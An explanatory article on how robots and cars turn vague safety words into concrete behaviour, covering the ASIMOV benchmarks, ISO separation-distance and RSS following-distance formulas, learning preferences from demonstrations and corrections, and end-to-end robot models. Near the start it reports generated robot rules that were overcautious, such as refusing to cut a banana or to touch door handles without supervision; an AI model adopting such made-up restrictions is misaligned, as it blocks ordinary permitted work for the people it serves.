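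Even at 87.7 per cent, Gemini disagreed with the human label about one time in eight. Whether that is good depends on how often people disagree with one another. People settled differences over the labels by voting, but the paper's main text gives no figure for how closely the voters agreed. Gemini did about as well as a person if a typical voter matched the majority 88 per cent of the time, but much worse if voters almost always agreed.

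Some rules were too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which Sermanet and colleagues note might suit a hospital but would severely limit a robot elsewhere.

Other rules were as vague as the instructions they were supposed to help with. One was that the robot should "move slowly and predictably when working near humans", but somebody still has to decide what "slowly" and "near" mean.

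### Later models and ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested newer models on a revised benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Given a written description of a situation, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74 per cent.

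The models also did worse with video than with text, although video is closer to what a robot sees. The gap was 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 per cent for GPT-5 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a third test, models received a prompt describing a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers broke the limits. After training on 200 more examples, a Google robotics model broke them less often than any other model.

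Five people labelled each written situation and each video, and the researchers removed items on which the labellers agreed too little. For videos, they required 60 per cent agreement and a standard deviation below 1 second in the labellers' estimates of the last moment to prevent the injury. For the pictures in the third test, at least 80 per cent of labellers had to agree that an object broke the robot's limits. This filtering gives the test clear answers but removes many borderline cases, where a vague word like "dangerous" is hardest to interpret.

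In July 2026, Google DeepMind released the models described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) and another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to the newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, the test measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for clarification when needed. The article also mentions improvements in following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, calls the test necessary but insufficient because it doesn't establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

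### Why agreeing about danger doesn't settle the distance

A model that matched every human label in ASIMOV could still steer a robot too close to people, because the labels record whether an instruction is undesirable but not how far away the robot should stay. Two people may agree that driving a robot into a child is undesirable, while one wants the robot to stay 30 cm away and the other 1.5 m.

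Asking people about pictures taken at different distances would help only if the researchers kept the pictures that people disagreed about. Suppose people's smallest acceptable distances between a robot and a child are spread evenly from 0.3 to 1.5 m. Nearly everyone will call 0.35 m too close and accept 1.45 m, but people will be evenly split at 0.9 m.

If the researchers keep only the pictures on which at least 80 per cent of people agree, they remove all those between 0.54 and 1.26 m. A model could then use any limit in that range and still get a perfect score, because it would match the majority on every remaining picture. However, a limit of 0.54 m would let the robot come closer than 80 per cent of people wanted.

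A better test would keep the disputed pictures and record each person's own limit. It would also need to include movement, since the right distance depends partly on how fast the robot and the child are moving. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, similarly criticizes question-and-answer tests in general, because a robot's actions can immediately change how dangerous a situation is.

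ASIMOV-2.0 does include one physical quantity, the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human ones on average. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.75 m in that time, more than the 0.54 m limit in the example.

Google DeepMind designs its robotics models to stop work when they detect a person in their operating area. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Someone also still has to decide how far the operating area extends.

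## "Keep a safe distance" as a formula: safety standards for robots and cars

Engineers can use a standards committee's formula to calculate how far a factory robot's protective zone has to extend. Self-driving cars have a similar formula for the gap to the car ahead. Both formulas give "a safe distance" an exact meaning before anyone speaks to the machine.

### Six terms for one distance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. Its method for keeping a robot at a protective distance from people is called speed and separation monitoring. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study that combines this method with limits on contact force, gives the formula for the distance:

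distance = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The formula assumes that a person starts walking straight at the robot, which must stop before they meet. The right-hand column below is an invented example, in which a robot arm moves at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 s.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.48 m |
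| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far an arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |
| Total | | 1.69 m |

The person's walking and reaching account for 1.33 m of the total. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, the distance falls only to 1.34 m.

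The sensor can affect the required distance more than the robot's speed does. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives an example in *3D detection zone* (2026). A camera system watches the space around a robot, and the machine takes 0.3 s to become safe. If the system can detect objects as small as 55 mm across, it will detect a forearm, and the zone has to begin 0.97 m from the nearest point the robot can reach. If it can detect only objects of 70 mm or more, it may miss a whole outstretched arm, and the distance rises to 1.45 m.

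Leaving out terms makes the distance look much smaller. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a very fast robot, without the allowances for reach and for error in the person's position. Its figures are also inconsistent. The robot is supposed to stop from 5 m/s in 100 ms and travel 5 cm while braking, but with even braking it would travel 25 cm, raising the total to about 0.44 m.

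Engineers also have some freedom in how they apply the formula. *Safe physical HRI* used half the robot's top speed to represent a robot that is slowing down. That is right for the braking distance, but the robot is still moving at full speed until it reacts.

### Where the walking speed comes from

The 1.6 m/s figure is a default for systems that don't measure how fast the person is moving. It comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place safety devices around machines, and DGUV confirms that the current edition still uses it. That edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), describes its speeds for walking and arm movements as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and explains the formulas and values in an annex.

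The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards a machine, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. In DGUV's example, somebody running at 4 m/s would travel 1.2 m before the machine was safe, more than the full 0.97 m distance.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, also uses 1.6 m/s, but for how fast a worker can reach into a metal press after pushing the start buttons. The history of this number is better documented. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1935 experiment with five men. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, and the experimenter rounded this up.

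Garnett and colleagues tested 60 people aged 19 to 30. From buttons at waist height, 95 per cent of them were slower than 1.51 m/s, so the old official number was adequate. From buttons at shoulder height, 95 per cent were slower than 2.83 m/s, and the official number would have protected fewer than 10 per cent. US safety researchers had warned in 1987 that this number did not protect every worker.

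In *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*, Garnett and colleagues (2017) do not connect the 1935 figure with ISO's walking speed, and the match may be a coincidence. But they note that American standards bodies later adopted the figure for robots and other automated systems, which shows how long a safety constant can outlast its evidence and how widely it can spread.

### What changed in 2025

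The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, only named speed and separation monitoring, while the 2025 edition explains how to do it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the two editions and found that the distance formulas are now in Annex L, which is "normative", meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow that annex. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, which apply when a robot is allowed to touch people, are in an annex that is formally only informative.

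Hartmann and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066 as "fully absorbed" into the new edition. However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers complete robot installations, refers only to "most of the requirements".

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people present are working adults. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its exclusions include medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, and consumer products for the home. A care-home robot that used the formula would therefore be following a rule written for a different setting.

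### Who can change a robot's numbers

An ISO committee on robotics wrote the standard with a European committee. National standards bodies have a right to be represented on ISO's committees. ISO reports that manufacturers, installers, safety authorities, employers and employees all had the chance to take part in the drafting.

The committee supplies the formula, but the engineers who install a robot supply most of the numbers, including its stopping time, its speed and the accuracy of the sensors. They can measure these or get them from a manufacturer. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires the robot's handbook to give its stopping distances. It also requires checksums and other protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings.

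Workers can undermine a setting without changing the software. In studies that DGUV describes, some people kept well clear of the protective zone, while others walked into it if doing so didn't slow their work much. As with Feng and colleagues' forbidden regions, a larger zone is not always better. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard so that people have less reason to bypass the system.

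*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes using workers' movements to revise the zones. A camera system records where people stand over time, and a program suggests new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, working speed and floor space. The robots in the study stop when someone enters an inner zone and speed up evenly as the person moves away through an outer one, so the graph of speed against distance resembles the output of a fuzzy controller. Recorded positions can show that a zone is inconvenient, but not how far away the workers would like the robot to be, because people also stand where the job requires.

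### "Reasonable care" between cars

Traffic law requires drivers to be careful without specifying a distance for every situation. Courts gradually work out what "reasonable care" means by ruling on accidents. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed defining reasonable care in advance with a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

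RSS starts from five rules in ordinary language, including "Do not hit someone from behind", "Do not cut-in recklessly" and a rule to be careful where visibility is limited. These rules are vague until formulas replace the words.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never *causes* an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not promise that it will never be in an accident, because a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from driving into it. This is one interpretation of "safe". A passenger who asks the car to keep a safe distance may care more about whether there is a crash than about who would be to blame for it.

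They also rejected a more cautious rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed. They argue that a car driving like that would block traffic in most countries.

### The following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is:

gap = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's reaction time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative value, the minimum gap is zero.

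Suppose, for illustration only, that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), t is 1 s, a is 3 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

1. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m before it reacts, and its speed rises to 23 m/s.
2. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 23² / 8 = 66.1 m to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
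4. The gap must be at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m.

If the rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s², the second step gives 44.1 m and the gap shrinks to 40.6 m. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above, with the rear car braking at 4 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| Rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| Reaction time is 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
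| Rear car does not accelerate while reacting | 45.0 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

The formula is exact, but in the same traffic situation it can require a gap of about 40 m or one of more than 80 m, depending on what the car assumes. Larger gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If all cars were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 1,060 cars an hour with a gap of 62.6 m and 1,580 with one of 40.6 m.

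When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the car to brake by at least b, once the reaction time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the absence of collisions.

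The proof depends on that condition. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter. A rear car that started 62.6 m behind, accelerated while reacting and then braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 23 km/h, even though it had followed the rule.

### Who sets the parameters for cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and self-driving cars, and for wet or icy roads. Engineers can measure how well a car brakes on ice, but setting B, how hard the car ahead might "reasonably" brake, means deciding which rare events a driver may ignore. A high value covers more of those events but makes the car drive very defensively.

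*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The formula for two cars meeting head-on in one lane also includes a judgement about fairness, since it requires the car going the wrong way to brake harder.

The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. For a set of traffic situations, it lists what a self-driving car's safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not set the numbers, so the company that builds the car must choose them unless a regulator does.

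### The case for a formula and the case against

The main advantage of a formula is that people can argue about it. When GPT-4o enters a buffer for "be extra careful near stairs", nobody can trace the number to a measurement. If a factory robot has to stay 1.69 m away, an engineer can see that half of that is an allowance for an outstretched arm, and can buy a better sensor. The same inputs always give the same distance, too, whereas Haiku could respond differently to "drastically" and "dramatically". (ISO sells its standards, though, so fewer people can check them than could check the RSS paper.)

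A formula also lets engineers test a rule without waiting for accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the software. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) sees RSS mainly as a way to break safety down into conditions that somebody can check, and less as a way to tell a car how to drive. However, the safety proof covers only the car's decisions, so the car may still get too close if its sensors mismeasure the gap.

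The drawback of a formula is that it responds only to the quantities in it. With its default walking speed, the ISO formula gives the same distance for a worker standing still as for one walking towards the robot. For a robot moving at 0.35 m/s, with the reaction and stopping times in the first example, it requires 0.55 m even before the allowance for reach. That is more than the roughly 0.36 m of clear space that Neggers and colleagues settled on as comfortable, so the robot would have to stop for people who were happy to walk past it. It would also come just as close to somebody who was frightened of it or carrying a pan of hot oil.

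Most words that people use at home have no such formula. "Safe distance" can have one because it depends on whether two bodies will collide, which engineers can calculate. "Gently", "quietly" and "toasty" depend on what a person feels or prefers. Committees could agree on limits for force, noise and temperature, but a robot can't work out how warm to run a bath from a limit that prevents burns. Still, the standards are more definite than a rule such as "move slowly" in a robot's written constitution.

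A formula can set a minimum distance, with the speaker free to ask for more. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not explain how this would work with spoken instructions. The table of contents of the part on robot installations lists remote control, control stations and cybersecurity, but not speech or instructions that an AI model interprets. The standard's protection of safety settings is still relevant. If a worker tells the robot "you can come a bit closer", a language model should not be able to reduce the protective distance from 1.69 m to 1.5 m. If she asks for more room, the model could keep the robot 2.5 m away without changing the protected setting.

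## Working out the meaning from demonstrations and corrections

The safety formulas for robots and cars don't cover how far to keep a mug of coffee from a laptop. Someone who wants to keep her laptop dry can show a robot by taking hold of its arm and moving the mug along the path she wants. The path includes the exact distances that "stay away" leaves out. But it doesn't include her reason, which the robot needs to choose the right path after somebody moves the laptop.

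Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a path that a person has demonstrated and looks for a rule for scoring paths that would make that path the best one. This reverses ordinary planning, in which the planner starts with the scoring rule and looks for the best path.

### Why one path fits many scores

People don't demonstrate perfectly, so these methods usually assume that a person is "noisily rational", meaning that she is more likely to choose a path the better it scores:

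probability of a path ∝ exp(score)

Suppose the straight path for the mug is 1 m long and passes close to a laptop and the edge of the table. The speaker guides the arm along a 1.4 m path that stays clear of both. Each path loses one point per metre, plus one point for each thing she cares about that it passes close to. The last column shows how likely she would be to choose her path over the straight one.

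| What she cares about | Straight path | Her path | Chance of her path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1.4 | 40% |
| Laptop only | −2 | −1.4 | 65% |
| Table edge only | −2 | −1.4 | 65% |
| Both | −3 | −1.4 | 83% |

Her path is the better one under three of the four scores. If all four were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now give "both" a probability of 33 per cent, and "laptop only" and "table edge only" 26 per cent each. A program that simply picks the best fit will choose "both", even if she has never thought about the table edge.

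The error does no harm until the scene changes. If the laptop is later in the middle of the table and the robot can only get around it by moving along the edge, the three scores can lead to different paths. Another demonstration with the laptop further from the edge would help the robot choose between the scores, and so would the instruction "Stay away from the laptop."

### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines the sentence with the demonstration. A robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table, near a laptop and a person. Its state is 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person and laptop and the height of the table.

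GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant. A neural network then learns a score from the demonstrations, with an extra penalty during training:

training loss = (misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in score when an irrelevant number changes)

To calculate the penalty, a program adds a random amount to one irrelevant number at a time and checks whether the network's score changes. If the person sat behind the laptop in every demonstration, a network that learned to avoid the person could fit the paths as well as one that learned to avoid the laptop. But its score would change whenever the program altered the person's position, so the penalty would push the network to base its score on the laptop's position. The researchers choose the penalty's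 weight, λ.

With a penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh a mistake by GPT-4o, such as wrongly marking the laptop's position as irrelevant. A simpler method would replace the numbers marked irrelevant with zeros, but after the same mistake, the network would never receive the laptop's position.

When the instruction is incomplete, GPT-5 first tries to complete it. It receives the sentence, the path the speaker demonstrated and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain how the paths differ. If the speaker said "Stay away" and her path rises higher above the table than the shortest path does, GPT-5 can infer "Stay away from the table."

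This works only if the path singles out one object. In the example with the laptop and the table edge, "Stay away" would fit both. In such cases, GPT-5 is prompted to return every plausible completion, and the network trains on all of them, including any that the speaker didn't mean.

### Results with clear instructions

Most of the tests used simulated speakers. For each of the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, a speaker wanted the mug close, wanted it far away or had no preference. Speakers could also have a preference about the mug's tilt, which makes 242 possible combinations. To test a learned score, Hwang and colleagues used it to rank pairs of new paths and counted how often the ranking matched the simulated speaker's preference.

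They compared Masked IRL with the method that replaces irrelevant numbers with zeros and with an older method that only gives the network the sentence as an extra input. Masked IRL always did at least as well as the older method, and up to 15 per cent better. It did well with as few as five demonstrations per speaker. To do equally well, the older method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and the method that uses zeros needed up to 33 per cent more.

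The network had already trained on 40 other simulated speakers before it was given the new ones, so the five demonstrations, which sound manageable for a resident at home, were not its only training data. The results also don't show whether it learned how far away to stay, because the researchers coded each preference as plus one, minus one or zero. A speaker could want the mug away from the laptop but couldn't specify a distance such as 30 cm.

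Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned score to choose a path from a recorded set, and measured how much worse that path was than the truly best one. This loss was 44.8 per cent smaller for Masked IRL than for the older method with GPT-4o's markings, and 59.4 per cent smaller with perfect markings.

### Results with unclear instructions

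In these tests, each simulated speaker had only one preference, which was to keep the mug close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The instruction left out either the object, as in "Stay close", or what to do about it, as in "Table". Each instruction came with ten demonstrations.

GPT-5's completions included the right sentence 76.4 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right between a third and a half of the time, since there were three objects and two options for each. The completed sentences also helped GPT-4o identify which numbers mattered.

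| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Unclear | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Unclear, completed by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

When given completed instructions, GPT-4o marked far fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant, but it still missed about one relevant number in eight. Missing a relevant number is the more serious error, because the training penalty then discourages the network from using something the speaker cares about.

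Masked IRL with completed instructions chose the better path 21.4 per cent more often than the older method did with the original ones. This comparison overstates Masked IRL's advantage, because a network that received only the word "table" couldn't tell whether to stay close to the table or away from it. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions. GPT-5 needs a demonstration to complete an instruction, so it can't help if the speaker calls "Stay away!" from the next room without giving one.

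### A written score as evidence

Engineers can be unclear too, even when they write the score themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths and writes a score that favours short routes and dirt. The robot then comes to lava, which her score doesn't cover.

Inverse reward design treats the written score as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a score that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

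P(written score | true score) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those places)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing scores. Those places had no lava, so she would have written the same score whether the true score penalises lava heavily or ignores it. The robot therefore can't rule out either possibility.

It then plans for the worst case. Suppose each step loses 1 point, a route across one patch of lava takes 4 steps, and a route around it takes 7. Taken literally, Alice's scoring makes the lava route better, at −4 against −7. If the robot allows for a possible extra penalty of 10 points for lava, the worst case for the short route is −14, so the robot goes around.

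In simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written score literally. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary. They also simulated the designers, so the tests don't show what mistakes real engineers make.

The same reasoning could apply to speech. If someone says "keep off the rug" in a flat without stairs, the robot shouldn't infer that she would let it go near stairs elsewhere. But the robot would need to know which situations she had in mind. It would also need to know what else she might have said, because the method, as described in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), takes the designer's options as known. An engineer can record both the situations and the alternatives, but a speaker rarely does.

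### Correcting a robot while it moves

A speaker can also correct the robot after seeing what it does. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to turn a spoken correction and a picture of the table into a map of costs, which the planner adds to its existing cost function. A restriction such as "stay away from the bottle" remains in force, while an instruction to go somewhere replaces the original goal only until the robot gets there.

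The planner failed in 6.4 per cent of simulated tasks. One correction fixed 81 per cent of those failures, and a second brought the total to 93 per cent. But in these cases the planner already had the right destination and was stuck on the way, so the figures don't show how well corrections fix a misunderstanding.

In a separate test on tasks the planner could already solve, the network worked from language alone. It succeeded with all instructions about speed and 95 per cent of those to stay away from something, but only 20 per cent of those to go behind something. When the table held two objects of the same type, the network drew a path to each.

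When they made the training data, the researchers decided what the vague parts of the instructions meant. They gave every request to slow down the same speed cost everywhere on the map. For "stay away", the cost kept falling with distance from the object's centre, so no distance counted as far enough. The planner had to balance that cost against reaching the goal.

A correction can also fix one movement without teaching the robot why it was wrong. In a demonstration, a real robot arm passed dangerously close to glass containers. The user told it to go past the bottom of a can of Spam instead, which kept it clear of the glass. The user didn't mention glass, so the robot would have no reason to avoid a wine glass the next day.

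### Combining a push with a phrase

Earlier systems learned from physical corrections alone. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car compares its planned path with the corrected one and gives more weight to whatever the correction improved. But steering away from the cone also changes the car's position in its lane, so the car may wrongly learn a preference about lanes too.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use the driver's words to separate the two. A language model decides which parts of the score the words concern, proposes a change in each weight, and rates its confidence. The new weight combines this with the push:

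change in weight = (u × push + words) / (c × u + 1)

Here "push" is the change the correction made to that part of the score, "words" is the change the language model proposes, and u is the model's uncertainty. The value c measures how firmly the system keeps the old weight, and it is low for anything the words concern and high for everything else.

For example, let c be 1, the push 0.2 and the proposed change 1. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones" and u is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.93. If she says only "Stay away!" and u is 10, it rises by 0.27, close to the 0.2 that the push alone would give.

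In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught the car more accurately with pushes and words together than with either alone. One participant said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle by mistake, and the words reduced the effect of the mistake. But the researchers had first shown everyone the driving they were supposed to teach. They had also decided what "Be careful" meant in their earlier tests with simulated drivers, where every phrase stood for avoiding cones.

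Newer work changes what the score contains as well as the weights. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the laptop to the score, broadening that entry to all electronics, and removing a bowl that doesn't matter. Twelve people rated this system better at understanding their intent than one that could only add things and one that could only remove them. But it has trouble with unusual personal preferences and doesn't account for the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". It relies on demonstrations to set the weights.

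### Demonstrations of danger

Some methods for learning which states are forbidden need recordings that may include violations, which can be difficult or unsafe to collect. For example, a person can show a robot how to cross a landing, but she won't send it down the stairs to show it what to avoid.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers what is forbidden from paths the expert could have taken but didn't. If she took the 9 m route when a 6 m route would have scored better, something on the shorter route was probably off limits. In simulations, this method identified forbidden states better than earlier methods that also learned only from recordings. It assumes that the expert's path was the best one allowed. If she took the long way to look out of the window, the robot may learn to avoid a safe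 part of the landing.

What a robot can learn from a demonstration also depends on the task, since a path across an empty room gives it little information about stairs. In Qiu, Chiu and Chou's *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the robot therefore chooses the start and end points for the next demonstration.

People can also point out danger safely by watching a robot in simulation. In Feldman, Vincent and colleagues' *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person stops each simulated run when it starts to look unsafe. From about 25 stops, a program can mark out a region that should contain a chosen share, such as 90 per cent, of the states where that person would stop the same robot in future. This suits a word like "dangerous" because the region reflects how cautious that person is, and someone else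 might let a drone fly past much faster.

### Late and mistaken corrections

By the time someone objects, the robot may have gone too far to change course. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, tested this with simulated arms controlled by trained neural networks. When the user changed the task after three short stretches of movement, one network completed the new task in 7 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 91 per cent if the arm first reversed its movements. But the arm reverses with its gripper open, so it could drop a full mug, and reversing cannot undo a spill.

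Processing the correction takes time too. In Abi Nader and colleagues' studies, recording the words, transcribing them and running the language models took roughly 3 to 6 seconds.

More demonstrations can average out random errors, such as those from a shaky hand. But if a person's limited reach always brings her too close to the laptop, more demonstrations will only make the robot more certain of the wrong distance. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a method that tries to do better than the demonstrator by learning what counts as progress from restricted demonstrations, then looking for a better way to achieve it. That can help when the goal is clear, but the robot must first know what the person means by "far enough".

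Spoken corrections can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for generally assuming they are correct, and proposes checking a correction against what the robot observes before acting on it. If a speaker says the cup is in the cupboard, the robot can open the cupboard and look. But if she says the robot came too close to her laptop, it can measure how close it came but not how much distance she wants.

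## Robots trained end to end, where no written score exists

Inverse reinforcement learning turns demonstrations into a score, which a planner uses to choose a path. A vision-language-action model has neither the score nor the planner. It maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. If someone tells it to put a mug down "well away from the laptop", the arm will pass the laptop at some distance, but no part of the program calculates what that distance should be.

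### From an image and a sentence to a movement

The details vary, but most of these models go through similar steps.

1. The model divides the camera images and the sentence into small pieces, called tokens, and turns each piece into a list of numbers.
2. A vision-language model processes the lists together, layer by layer, so the numbers for "mug" come to depend on what is in the picture.
3. An action generator turns the result into a short series of movements. For an arm, each movement is often seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper.
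4. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the approach, wrote movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA-OFT directly predicts the numbers that describe a movement. π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate part, the action expert, that uses a method called flow matching to refine random numbers into a movement.

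These models learn to move mostly by copying. A person steers the robot through a task, and somebody labels the recording with a sentence such as "put the mug on the table". Training adjusts the model until its movements resemble the person's. A vague word's effect on the movement therefore depends on the training method and on the recordings whose labels contain the word.

Suppose three recordings are labelled "carefully put down the mug", and the demonstrators moved the mug past a laptop at distances of 20, 30 and 70 cm. If we consider only this distance, a model trained to minimise the absolute error, as OpenVLA-OFT is, will learn the median, 30 cm. A model trained to minimise the squared error will learn the mean, 40 cm. A flow-matching model learns to reproduce the spread, so it may pass at 20 cm on one run and 70 cm on the next. Engineers choose between these methods for other reasons,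 probably without thinking of the choice as a decision about what "carefully" means.

The labels can also be inadequate. If the annotators wrote "put down the mug" for careful and hasty recordings alike, the model has no examples of what "carefully" changes. If they wrote "carefully" only when the robot was holding a wine glass, the model may associate the word with wine glasses.

After training, nobody can look up the robot's margin as they could in Feng and colleagues' form, because none of π0.5's roughly 3 billion parameters specifies it. An engineer could run the robot many times and measure how close it comes to the laptop, but the measurements would apply only to scenes like those tested.

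Researchers can learn something about what happens inside these models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) notes that other researchers have changed a model's speed and lifting height by fixing the output of particular neurons. This gives engineers a way to adjust the movement, but it doesn't reveal what speed the model associates with "slowly". Concepts also tend to be spread across features. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features in five models, between 28 and 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task were unaffected, depending on the model.

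### Taking the words away

Before asking what a model takes "carefully" to mean, it makes sense to check whether the words affect the robot's movements at all. Grant and colleagues tested this by removing or changing the instruction in simulated tasks, many of them from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark. The scene gives strong clues about what to do in LIBERO's "object" tasks but leaves several possibilities open in its "goal" tasks. The table shows how often each model completed the task.

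| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction for the object tasks. For the ten goal tasks, none of the four models that Grant and colleagues tested did much better without an instruction than a robot that always did the same task, which would succeed about 10 per cent of the time. So the instruction does steer these models when the picture doesn't show which task to do.

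SmolVLA shows why an empty prompt is an imperfect test of whether a model relies on its instructions. The version trained for the LIBERO benchmark failed all 500 object tasks without an instruction, and it also failed when the prompt was a single token or something irrelevant. A version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, completed 82 per cent of the easy tasks there without an instruction and 85 per cent with the correct one. The LIBERO version may rely on the words, or it may fail whenever the prompt looks unlike those in its training.

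Naming the wrong object avoids some of this problem, because the sentence still looks normal. GR00T N1.5 ignored the change and went for the original object, which the instruction no longer asked for, in 50 per cent of runs, and X-VLA did so in 60 to 90 per cent.

Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of the task. π0.5 did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 86.7 per cent when told to do it. The difference could easily be chance, but "do not" plainly failed to stop the model. That is a serious fault in a robot that may be told not to go near the stairs.

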